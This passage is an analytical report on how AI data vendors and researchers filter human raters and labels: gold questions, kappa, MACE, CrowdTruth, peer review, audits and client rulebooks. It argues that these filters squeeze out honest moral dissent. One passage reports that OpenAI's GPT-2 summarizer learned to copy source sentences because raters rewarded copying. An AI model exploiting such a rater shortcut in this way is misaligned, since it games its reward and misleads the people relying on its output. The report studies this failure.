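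OpenAI wanted responses in under 30 minutes and about 5,000 labels an hour, according to a customer case study, *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*. In November 2019, Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* described the challenge as maintaining quality "without having labelers check each other's work" and called the solution "automatic benchmark mining". Scale filed its patent seven weeks later. Two of the inventors, Akshat Bubna and Shariq Hashme, are the Scale employees whom Ziegler and colleagues thank by name for their work on data collection, so the patent and the GPT-2 project probably draw on much the same system.

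Scale first used OpenAI's instructions to teach the task to a few trusted raters. These raters labeled a large set of items, and Scale used the items on which several of them agreed as benchmarks. It then mixed the benchmarks into its freelancers' work, varied how often each freelancer got one based on its confidence in that person, and dropped those who did badly. It sometimes also checked labels against a few gold answers from OpenAI's researchers.

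If a vendor uses only items on which trusted raters agree, it keeps many contested items out of the test set, which helps dissenters. The number excluded depends on which raters the vendor trusts. Suppose one trusted rater in five would choose A on the care-home question. Three trusted raters picked at random would all choose B, and so let the question into the test set, about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Five would do so about a third of the time. If no trusted rater would choose A, the question always becomes a test question, and dissenters fail it.

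Ziegler and colleagues checked the data's quality afterward. For each of two tasks, two researchers labeled 100 items that five raters had already judged. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same text out of four.

| Who is compared | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% (± 2) | 46% (± 2) |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% (± 5) | 38% (± 5) |
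| Two researchers | 62% (± 5) | 61% (± 5) |

Even the two researchers who designed the tasks disagreed on nearly four items in ten. If Scale had used one researcher's answers as the gold answers for a random sample of items and required 70 percent accuracy, the other would probably have failed. Scale's actual benchmark questions were presumably easier, because trusted raters had agreed on the answers.

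When judging summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not have in mind. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary copied its source, a quick way to check accuracy. The trained model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. OpenAI failed to catch the shortcut and blamed the demand for instant labels, which had made quality control harder. Benchmarks from trusted raters also can't catch a shortcut that those raters take.

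The project reveals little about moral disagreement. Its closest thing to a moral rule was an instruction to reject sexually explicit or offensive continuations, however cheerful. But it shows how hard it is to score raters on matters of taste. Ziegler and colleagues note that the ambiguity of these judgments made it difficult for honest raters to be consistent and for anyone to spot bad raters quickly. They had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and when most scores clustered around values such as 7 and 8, simple strategies could fool the filter.

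Scale's filter also worked too slowly for OpenAI's setup. By the time it identified a poor rater, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's labels. The filter discarded other labels before delivery, and Ziegler and colleagues write that "none of these details are exposed to customers". Without those details, a client can't tell whether the rejected raters were careless or had a different opinion.

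Scale AI was still using gold answers in 2024, when it said that it qualified the experts who evaluate models for its public leaderboards partly through "golden tasks with known answers". The phrase "known answers" fits coding and mathematics questions much better than family dilemmas.

### Raters who recognize the test questions

Hidden test questions work only if raters can't identify them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) built a system that lets raters find them together. Gold answers are expensive, so a job has far fewer test questions than ordinary items and shows each one to more people. The system exploits this pattern.

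Suppose a client wants three labels for each of 2,000 items. If each page has nine ordinary items and one test question, the job takes about 667 pages. With 50 test questions, each appears about 13 times, while an ordinary item appears three times. Raters can see this pattern only by pooling their records.

In the system that Checco and colleagues designed, each rater installs a browser plug-in that strips identifying details from the page, turns each task into a short digital fingerprint and sends the fingerprints to a shared server. The server groups fingerprints that are nearly identical, so changing a few words in a test question doesn't disguise it. Once the server has about 30 records, it can start checking whether the tasks fall into a common group and a rare one. If they do, the plug-in shows raters how likely each question on their screen is to be a test, but it doesn't supply the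 answers.

Checco and colleagues tested the detection on real data from a popular crowdsourcing platform and studied how raters behaved when a plug-in flagged suspected test questions. Raters spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring for clients, but someone who only wanted the money could use the same warnings to take care only on the test questions.

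Contested items would create another problem. A dissenter who recognized the care-home question as a test could choose B there and answer similar questions honestly elsewhere. The client would then receive the dissenter's views, but the test score would no longer reflect their ordinary work. Checco and colleagues don't examine this case. They say a gold question should have an objective, unambiguous answer, which the care-home question lacks.

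Raters may be able to spot test questions without software. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that Scale's benchmarks became distinguishable from ordinary items as training went on, because the benchmarks came from the original GPT-2 while the new items came from a model whose style was changing. An attentive rater could have noticed the difference. Vendors can replace their test questions more often, but they then need more gold answers, which makes automatic methods like Scale's more attractive.

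### What Surge AI says about its own checks

Surge AI has criticized scoring raters by how well they match the majority. In its article on rater agreement, it describes asking five of its raters whether a tweet was funny. Three said no. A vendor that took the majority's answer as correct would penalize the other two, although they only had a different sense of humor. Surge also warns that raters who know they are scored on agreement have a reason to coordinate their answers. Its chief executive made a related argument in an interview, which Weights & Biases' *The Startup Powering the Data Behind AGI* summarizes as saying that agreement between raters fails as a measure for complex tasks such as poetry and mathematics.

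These are a vendor's claims, and the article also advertises Surge's workforce as free of groupthink. In its answers to customers' questions, Surge AI lists "gold standards, outlier detection" and multiple labelers among its quality controls, and says clients can require an exam. If Surge applied these controls to humor, it could remove the same two raters, and neither the article nor the list explains how it avoids that. Surge AI now describes its work as teaching models "values, taste" and other subtle things, so its clients have good reason to ask who writes the gold standards and which raters count as outliers.

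## Statistical filters that remove raters and items with low agreement

Most items in a job have no gold answer. Vendors and clients check these items by comparing raters' answers with each other, then remove raters who often disagree with the others or items on which raters are split.

### Majority vote and Cohen's kappa

The simplest substitute for a gold answer is a majority vote, which treats the most common label as correct. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters chose the hedged Answer B on the care-home question, so B counts as correct and the other 30 raters lose a point.

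Few clients pay for 100 labels per item. If a vendor picks three raters at random from the same pool, B wins about 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) and A wins about 22 percent. When A wins, any rater who chose B loses the point. This luck evens out over many items, but a rater who regularly disagrees with the majority still ends up with a lower score.

Spam raters can also outvote careful ones if several of them get the same item and click the same option. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) points out that a common way to cheat is to click the same option every time, often the first.

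Cohen's kappa, which appeared earlier as a pass mark, allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. Both choose the hedged answer on 65 pairs and the direct one on 15, so p_o is 0.80. Overall, one rater chose the hedged answer 80 times and the other 70 times. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have matched on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. A vendor can score a rater by averaging that rater's kappas with every colleague.

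Kappa is unreliable when one label is much more common than the others. If two raters each choose the hedged answer 95 times out of 100 and agree on 92 pairs, chance agreement is 90.5 percent and kappa is only 0.16. Hovy and colleagues saw this in a task about word meanings, where nearly all the raters were right. Raters' average kappa correlated only 0.13 with how often they were correct, compared with 0.81 for their plain agreement rate.

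A more serious flaw in both measures is that removing the rater who agrees least always raises agreement among the rest, however good that rater's work was. Neither measure sets a stopping point, so a vendor could keep removing raters until only one was left.

### How MACE estimates competence

A vendor that knew the right answers could work out which raters to trust, and one that knew which raters to trust could work out the right answers. MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a statistical model that estimates both together. It makes four assumptions about how rater j comes to label item i:

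1. The item has one true label, T_i, which nobody has observed.
2. The rater is spamming on the item with probability 1 − θ_j. The number θ_j is the rater's competence.
3. A rater who is not spamming gives the true label.
4. A rater who is spamming picks a label according to a personal pattern, ζ_j, which is the same for every item. The pattern might be "A half the time, B half the time" or "always A".

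The probability that rater j gives label a when the true label is t is then

P(a | t) = θ_j × [a = t] + (1 − θ_j) × ζ_j(a)

where the square bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The software starts with random values for every θ and ζ, calculates which true labels those values make likely, uses the labels to improve the values, and repeats. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the best fit.

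They acknowledge that the third assumption is unrealistic, because people who try hard still make mistakes, but it kept the model simple and worked well on their data. They used tasks that experts had already answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which of two events came first. In the best version of MACE, estimated competence correlated with raters' real accuracy at 0.90 or higher on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for plain agreement. On the sentence task, MACE recovered 93 percent of the experts' labels, compared with 90 percent for majority vote.

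Moral questions break the first assumption. Suppose a batch has 20 items. Twelve are clear, and the right answer is A on six of them and B on the other six. Eight are contested in the same way as the care-home question, and because most raters choose the hedged Answer B, the model settles on B as the true label for all eight. An honest dissenter gets every clear item right and chooses the direct Answer A on every contested one. These are the values that fit each kind of rater best:

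| Rater | Competence θ | Spamming pattern ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the estimated true label every time | 1.00 | None needed |
| Honest dissenter | 0.43 | Always A |
| Clicks A every time | 0 | Always A |
| Clicks at random | 0 | Half A, half B |

The dissenter chose A on every item whose true label is A, so the model's pattern for answers given without reading must never produce B. Of the 14 items whose true label is supposedly B, the dissenter chose B on six, or 43 percent. Because MACE has no setting for a second defensible answer, its best available explanation for a careful rater with a steady moral view is someone who pays attention 43 percent of the time and otherwise clicks A without reading.

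The better-performing version fits this case even less well because it favors competence values near 0 or 1. This preference is based on the theory that people either try to get the right answer or don't care, and that almost nobody tries a little. The dissenter in this example tried on every item but matched the estimated labels on 60 percent of them.

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to give some raters' votes more weight than others', so a dissenter's labels would stay in the data but count for less. Other researchers have since set a minimum θ, MACE's estimate of a rater's reliability, and removed the raters who fall below it.

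### Testing the filters on known spam raters

To find out whom these filters remove, researchers need data in which someone has already identified the spam raters by other means. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found two such datasets in *Balancing Quality and Variation*.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had all of them judge every conversation. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. Raters answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics. Nearly 22 percent of the conversations were about race and 14 percent about politics, so raters had plenty to disagree about. After the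 rating was finished, the researchers rejected 19 raters for poor quality, for example because they had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

The other dataset is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small online jobs. It asked for their opinions about their work, so an unusual answer isn't a mistake. Its creators had marked 40 workers as spammers.

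Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater in four ways: average kappa, MACE competence, a system called CrowdTruth, and random numbers for comparison. CrowdTruth tries to allow for ambiguous items. Its score for a rater is a product,

worker quality = (agreement with the combined label) × (agreement with other workers)

and each kind of agreement counts for less on items that divide people. Agreement with a high-scoring worker also counts for more, so the software has to recalculate all the scores repeatedly until they settle.

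The allowance for ambiguity may not help a dissenter much. In a simplified version, an item's weight could be the chance that two random raters agree on it. An item that splits raters 90 to 10 would have a weight of 0.82, and one that splits them 70 to 30 would have 0.58. Being in the minority on the 70–30 item would still count against a rater about 70 percent as much as being in the minority on the 90–10 item.

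For each method, Fleisig and colleagues removed progressively more of the lowest-scoring raters and checked how many raters the filter had classified correctly.

| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Items | 350 | 16 |
| Answer options | 3 | 7 |
| Raters marked as spam | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Raters classified correctly if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |
| Filters that did better than removing nobody | Kappa and MACE, while removing under 10% | None |

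A filter makes more correct decisions than keeping everyone only if more than half of the people it removes are spam raters, because removing a spam rater adds one correct decision and removing an honest rater takes one away. In the MTurk survey, no filter did better than keeping everyone at any cutoff, because at least half of the workers it removed were ones the survey's creators had considered genuine.

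Accuracy was highest when the filters removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of raters. In DICES that is two to five people, so even the best setting left at least 14 of the 19 spam raters in the data.

For each item, Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average answer of the raters left after filtering with the average answer of everyone not marked as spam. In the MTurk survey, the difference hardly changed while the filters removed fewer than 5 percent of raters, but grew when they removed more. In DICES, CrowdTruth increased the difference much faster than the other methods. All three filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers to each item, and CrowdTruth reduced it most, even though it allows for ambiguity. Removing raters at random generally didn't reduce the variety. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that people who want to preserve differences of opinion should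 remove fewer than 5 percent of raters on the basis of their labels alone.

A vendor that believes 15 or 20 percent of its raters are cheating will find that limit hard to accept. It could still catch more of them by also checking other evidence, such as completion times and test questions with unambiguous answers, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend.

### Spam raters who agree with everyone

The filters did poorly partly because the spam raters didn't behave as expected. Most had scores and answer patterns much like those of honest raters. The spam raters that a filter could identify, mainly in DICES, gave nearly the same answer every time, so they were less random than honest raters, whose answers varied with the conversations.

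Aroyo and colleagues' rejection criteria partly explain this. One reason they rejected raters was for giving every conversation the same label, so the 19 were bound to include raters with fixed answers. The criteria may have missed spam raters who clicked at random but took their time.

Fleisig and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which they knew which raters were spammers. When the spammers clicked at random, kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth all detected them well. When the spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody. MACE detected all of them in DICES but failed on the MTurk survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so raters who always gave it appeared to be right nearly every time.

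A rater can get a high agreement rate by always clicking the answer that usually wins. On an item where 70 percent of raters choose B, a rater who always clicks B matches a randomly chosen colleague 70 percent of the time. An average rater matches a colleague only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, because some raters are in the minority. Always clicking B beats the average on any two-option item where B is the majority answer, unless everyone chooses it. If the hedged answer wins on most items in a batch, someone who clicks it without reading can have a higher agreement rate than most raters who read everything, and the raters who prefer the direct answer will have the lowest rates.

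In the simulations, kappa resisted this no better than CrowdTruth did, although its formula should help by giving a score of exactly 0 to any pair of raters in which one always gives the same answer and the other doesn't. One possible reason is that kappa is undefined for two raters who both give the same single answer for every item. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the software has to fill in some value.

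Two datasets are weak evidence for general rules. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 but had to reject 20, mostly because nobody had recorded which raters were spammers or the records no longer existed. Neither of the remaining two consists of preference comparisons between model answers, and 16 survey questions give any filter little data. The spam labels are also other researchers' judgments, so if some of the 19 rejected DICES raters sincerely thought that every conversation was safe, removing them would still count as a success in the study.

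### Removing the item instead of the rater

A client can also keep all its raters and delete the items they disagree about. MACE has an option that leaves out the items whose true label is least certain. When Hovy and colleagues left out the least certain 10 percent, accuracy rose from 93 to 95 percent on the sentence task and from 94 to 97 percent on the event-ordering task. The option is useful when uncertain labels are probably wrong.

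Filtering moral questions by rater agreement removes the contested ones first. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gives a rough idea of how many. In that study, about 100 raters judged whether actions in short scenarios broke moral rules, with three raters per question. All three agreed on 83 percent of the questions about clear scenarios and 70 percent of those about deliberately ambiguous ones. A client that kept only unanimous labels would therefore lose 17 percent of the clear questions and 30 percent of the ambiguous ones. If it required only two matching labels out of three, it would lose less than 1 percent of the clear questions and about 6 percent of the ambiguous ones.

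*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early test of whether language models can predict common moral judgments. The researchers deliberately excluded scenarios that people disagreed about. They collected more than 130,000 examples, mostly from MTurk workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, then had other workers relabel the scenarios and threw out those with low agreement. They told the people writing everyday moral scenarios to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They also took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, but kept a post only if at least 100 users voted and at least 95 percent agreed.

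The care-home question would easily fail that last rule. Of the raters in the example who read it properly and understood the instructions, 60 chose B and 15 chose A, which is 80 percent agreement.

In their documentation, Hendrycks and colleagues warn against using ETHICS for dilemmas or for questions on which people differ significantly. They published about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts as a separate set to test whether a model could tell disputed cases from clear ones. The models of 2020 did poorly, scoring between 56 and 69 percent where guessing would give 50.

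They also had ten workers in India relabel each of the short everyday scenarios in the test set. The majority of the ten matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. This is weaker evidence of shared values across cultures than the figure suggests, because it covers only scenarios on which English-speaking Western workers had already agreed, and up to four of the ten Indian workers could have disagreed with a label that counted as a match.

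### How HelpSteer2 handled disagreement

ETHICS was mainly a test. HelpSteer2, which the chipmaker NVIDIA released in 2024, is a dataset for training reward models, and its creators published unusually full details of how they filtered it. NVIDIA hired about 1,000 raters in the United States through Scale AI. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, explain that the raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Disagreements went through these steps:

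1. Three raters scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it.
2. NVIDIA kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most.
3. Scale AI had at least two people review each rater's work and ran automated checks. It removed all the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others.
4. NVIDIA dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either of its two answers still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10 percent of the samples.

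NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings they collected. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

The first two steps can remove a disagreement while keeping the item. Suppose 80 percent of raters would give the direct answer to the care-home question a 1 because it takes a side, and 20 percent would give it a 4 for the same reason. The first three raters would include people from both camps 48 percent of the time. Their scores would then differ by 3 points, and two more raters would join. At least three of the five would always share a score, so NVIDIA would keep three identical scores and discard the other two.

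The result would be three 1s about 94 percent of the time and three 4s about 6 percent of the time. A view that 20 percent of raters hold would account for 6 percent of the scores, and the dataset would contain no sign of disagreement. Milder disagreement would remain in the data, because a 1 and a 3 are only 2 points apart and would not trigger the extra raters.

NVIDIA measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large gaps between scores more than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first data collected to 0.706 after the first three steps and 0.791 after the last. Some of the first increase came from clearer instructions, since NVIDIA and Scale AI had worked out how the rules applied to awkward cases. But keeping the closest scores and dropping the items with the widest gaps would raise kappa even if everyone's scores were equally thoughtful.

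NVIDIA filtered so heavily because Wang and colleagues had found early on that inconsistent scores could make it harder for a model to learn what makes an answer better. They also recognized that raters can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. A reward model trained on the finished data ranked first on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in June 2024, although the dataset was about a tenth the size of others in use.

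The filter probably removed more factual disagreements than moral ones. Over 95 percent of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and raters' helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. When two raters differ by 3 points on such prompts, one of them may well have missed an error. The same rule would have a different effect on a dataset of requests for personal advice.

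### How common this filtering is

Published papers give some idea of how often researchers filter their data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| What the papers reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control or filtering after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
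| Majority vote to settle disagreements | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Keeping the full spread of labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |

When researchers reported how they settled disagreements, they took a majority vote in 336 tasks and kept the spread of labels in 14. Quality control was also more common on subjective and social topics, such as hate speech and bias, where honest disagreement is most likely. Among papers that used crowdworkers, 72 percent of those on these topics reported quality control after collection, compared with 62.5 percent of the rest.

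The filtering figures are approximate because they include attention checks and test questions as well as agreement filters, and some researchers surely filter without mentioning it. Even people found the category hard to apply. Pairs of researchers who read the same papers to create a reference set agreed only 66 percent of the time on whether a task involved filtering. Once Kunilovskaya and colleagues allowed for how rare one of the answers was, this was not much better than chance.

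Some researchers filter for agreement though they doubt it suits their data. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. But peer reviewers may still ask for agreement scores and treat low ones as a sign of bad data.

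Vendors can withhold the details of their filters, and Zhao and colleagues report that vendors may also refuse to tell clients who the raters are, including where they live and which demographic groups they belong to. Without this information, a client can't check whether filtering removed more people from one group than from another.

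## Reviewers, overrides and the rulebook they enforce

Unlike statistical filters, which only compare labels, reviewers reread the work. A reviewer who opens the care-home comparison therefore has a chance to tell an honest dissenter from someone who clicked at random. But reviewers work from a rulebook too, and people above them check how they apply it.

### From submission to score

Katya, the Mercor worker, spent several hours on each task, and other workers then reviewed her work, 凤凰网 reports. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform for language model work, the reviewers are fellow contributors. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) calls the system "our peer-to-peer reviewing process".

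Some projects add more layers. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes one in which raters marked personal information in text. Candidates needed a quality score of at least 85 percent to start production work. A quality assurance team then monitored them, followed by quality managers. Reviewers had a rubric that raters couldn't see, and the project calculated raters' quality scores from the reviews. Hiding the rubric does little harm when raters are deciding whether some digits are a phone number, but on the care-home question, a rater who chose Answer A might never learn which criterion that answer had failed.

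Raters sometimes get to explain their scores. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an article for WIRED, Ruth Fowler describes grading a chatbot's answers to people who had asked whether their feelings were justified or someone's behavior was acceptable. Fowler scored each answer from 1 to 5 and wrote a justification. The project had about ten team leaders and data managers, and a daily Zoom session for discussing difficult tasks. A written justification shows that the rater has read the answer, but a dissenting score will stand only if the reviewer is free to accept a reason that goes against the rules.

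Peer review can remove dissenters even if reviewers never consult a rulebook. Suppose 80 percent of careful raters prefer the hedged Answer B on questions like the care-home one, and 20 percent prefer the direct Answer A. Reviewers drawn from the same group replace any label they disagree with. They change A to B on 16 percent of items (0.2 × 0.8) and B to A on another 16 percent (0.8 × 0.2), so A keeps its 20 percent share of the labels.

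Reviewers overrule 80 percent of the contested judgments made by a rater who prefers A, but only 20 percent of those made by a rater who prefers B. If a fifth of the work is contested and everyone gets the rest right, the first rater scores 84 percent on average and the second 96 percent. If a vendor required 85 percent, most of the raters it dropped would be those who prefer A. If it then promoted reviewers from among the remaining raters, hardly any raters or reviewers would choose A.

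Raters have little power to challenge a review. In April 2025, Scale AI announced that it had piloted a way for Outlier contributors to ask for more context on feedback. This would help someone who had misread a rule. The announcement doesn't mention a way to overturn a reviewer's decision, so a rater who sincerely disagrees might get a better explanation but no change in score.

Raters also don't always know why they lose access to work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India who compared pairs of model answers. Outlier suspended the worker's account for an alleged policy breach and, the worker says, didn't properly answer questions about it. Fowler went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an extract in Longreads (2026). Each time, the work screen and chat channel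 disappeared without warning or explanation. Neither case shows that a reviewer's score caused the loss of access. But raters who can't find out what gets people removed have good reason to treat every correction as a warning.

### Audits and self-correction

Rereading everything is expensive, so senior staff may check only a sample. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training systems that screen text for safety, describes such an audit. Two or three times a week, project leads rechecked a random sample of at least 15% of finished items. They sent raters their corrections, with short explanations based on the guidelines. Between batches, raters got at least one eight-hour day to correct their earlier labels, and the project trained them to find items by keyword search.

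An audit like this can change many more labels than it samples. If a rater has labeled 20 items on one contested subject, there is a 96 percent chance that a lead will check at least one of them (1 − 0.85²⁰). If the lead corrects it, the rater can search for the keyword and change the other 19. Raters were not allowed to view or change one another's labels, which should have kept them from copying, but the leads' corrections could still push everyone in the same direction.

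This fixes misunderstandings efficiently. But if raters who honestly disagree change their answers for the same reason, the corrected labels will make it look as if they had agreed all along.

*RE-AD* (2026) describes a way to check work earlier, by having language models compare labels with the client's guidelines in real time. Its developers want to replace what they call a "reactive, punitive audit model" with assistance. On items they class as subjective, the system gives advice but can't block the rater's answer, so a dissenter could still submit A. However, the developers report an 82 percent acceptance rate, which suggests that raters usually follow the system's advice. The rate for subjective items alone would be useful to know, since raters may find it hard to ignore advice based on a paying client's guidelines.

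### Meetings to settle disagreements

Vendors can also require raters to meet and settle their differences. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report on GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company that supplies Google with raters. The newspaper spoke to ten current and former employees, one of whom said her work included choosing which of two responses best followed the guidelines. Other raters then judged the same case, and if their ratings differed, they held a "consensus meeting". In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

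That is one worker's account, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Meetings can also improve the data, because a rater who notices an invented source can point it out to one who missed it. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

Suppose careful raters judge the care-home question in pairs, and 20 percent of raters prefer A. At first, 32 percent of pairs will disagree (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and after the meetings all pairs will agree. If A's supporters win half of the arguments, A is still the final answer for 20 percent of pairs, and the client loses only the record of the disagreement. If the pairs instead consult a rulebook that favors B, A is the final answer only when both raters chose it at the start, which happens in 4 percent of pairs.

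A forceful colleague and a clear rule both produce perfect agreement, but the rule shifts the answers much further toward the client's view. A client that receives only the final ratings can't tell which one produced the agreement.

### What Surge and Meta asked raters to enforce

The Surge AI safety rulebook described earlier ran to 83 pages, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025). Surge told raters that most of its rule changes let chatbots do more than before. It also warned raters who marked a response as unsafe but personally thought it was fine: "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it".

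This gives the rater's own opinion some weight, but only when it is more lenient than the rules. A rater who thinks a response is fine has a reason to reread a rule that seems to forbid it. The passage gives no such reason to a rater who thinks a response is harmful but finds that the rules allow it.

Surge forbade the essay about a gay agenda but allowed the joke about gay people because the user may only want harmless humor. One careful rater might think that any such joke singles people out. Another might want the chatbot to write the essay as an exercise in arguing a position the user doesn't hold. A reviewer applying Surge's rules would have to mark both raters wrong.

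Other rules leave workers even less discretion. Surge prohibited medical advice and told workers to use a disclaimer that sends the user to a professional. It also told them to put claims about AI taking over the world under "Unrelated to Safety". Inc. reads too much into this rule when it takes it to mean that superintelligent AI isn't a cause for concern, because a prediction can be harmless to read even if the event it predicts would be terrible.

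Futurism concluded from the document that chatbots' "conscience is outsourced" to poorly paid workers. But if raters followed these rules closely, most of the moral judgment came from whoever wrote the rules. Surge apparently did, since it called the document internal research and Inc. doesn't attribute it to any client.

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries Jeff Horwitz's Reuters investigation of Meta's rulebook. Meta confirmed that the rulebook was authentic. Its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and so had its chief ethicist.

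Meta's standards define which outputs are acceptable, but Meta wrote that these weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A reviewer could therefore use the standards to reject an unacceptable answer, but often not to choose between two acceptable ones. Meta prohibited definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice in language such as "I recommend". If Answer A told the user, "I recommend the care home for your father's health", a reviewer might have grounds to reject it. If it only argued that the parent's wishes should come first, the rule would probably not apply, and the reviewer would need another reason to prefer Answer B.

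The standards also allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. A rater who marked such a conversation as unacceptable would have broken the rules, and a reviewer would have had to correct the label. After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta removed them, and its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed. There is no evidence that any rater objected. But if one had, Meta's later position would have matched the rejected label, and the company might have learned of the problem from the objection before Reuters asked about it.

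### When the client has left a gap

Even a 200-page rulebook can't cover everything, so vendors add their own rules. Surge's list of approved and banned websites, for example, was part of a project to make Claude sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had not known about the list until that day, beSpacific reports. A reviewer who enforced the list would have been applying Surge's opinion of which sources to trust to data that Anthropic was buying.

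It can also be hard to tell whose rule a rater is following. In April 2025, according to the report that Casilli reproduces, GlobalLogic sent its raters new guidelines under which repeating hate speech was not a safety violation if the model hadn't produced it first. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said the model could now repeat a racial slur if the user had already used it. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed. In December 2024, though, it had added an exception to its rules on prohibited uses for cases, such as art or education, where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

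The Guardian suggests that the two changes are connected. If so, somebody replaced a question about public benefit with a much simpler one about who used the word first. A rater can check who used it first by reading the conversation, but a user can type a slur to a chatbot without any artistic or educational purpose. The Guardian doesn't establish whether Google or GlobalLogic made the change.

Without a rule, a vendor may try to guess what the client wants. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews with raters, managers and engineers. In one project, a potential client gave the Buenos Aires company video of a gas station and more freedom than usual, letting the team invent its own categories for the vehicles. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car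 and whether ambulances needed their own category. Nati, a quality analyst, said they tried to imagine what the client would value.

### How the client's reading prevails

At the Buenos Aires company, a reviewer named Elisabeth took raters' questions to a team leader, who could take them to quality assurance, who could ask the client. When the interviewer asked whether the client had the final say, she said yes. She had once been sure she was reading the instructions correctly, but when the client corrected her, she concluded that she had been wrong all along. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at several companies to define quality, most said in some form that it meant doing what the client expects.

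At the Sofia company, workers classified faces by sex, age and ethnicity using a list from the client. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this reliably from a photograph, but the workers found it easy. Miceli and colleagues argue that the workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. That may be right, but the workers may simply have agreed with the labels. It is hard to tell which from the interviews, especially in Sofia, where many workers spoke limited English and gave simplified answers. The study also covered only images.

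*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a later study that Miceli co-wrote, includes text and is closer to the moral judgments in chatbot training. It is based on 55 interviews and 210 sets of instructions from a company in Argentina and three platforms operating in Venezuela. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker who labeled hateful posts, said the examples in the instructions were simple but the real posts weren't, so he had to interpret them. If he labeled a post hateful and the client disagreed, the client would mark his work as wrong. His example was "kick the latinos out", which he expected the client to consider acceptable but a Latino would read differently.

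Gonzalo dissents honestly and has relevant knowledge, but by his account the check would count that knowledge as an error. In another interview for the study, a machine learning engineer at a German company stated the general rule: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

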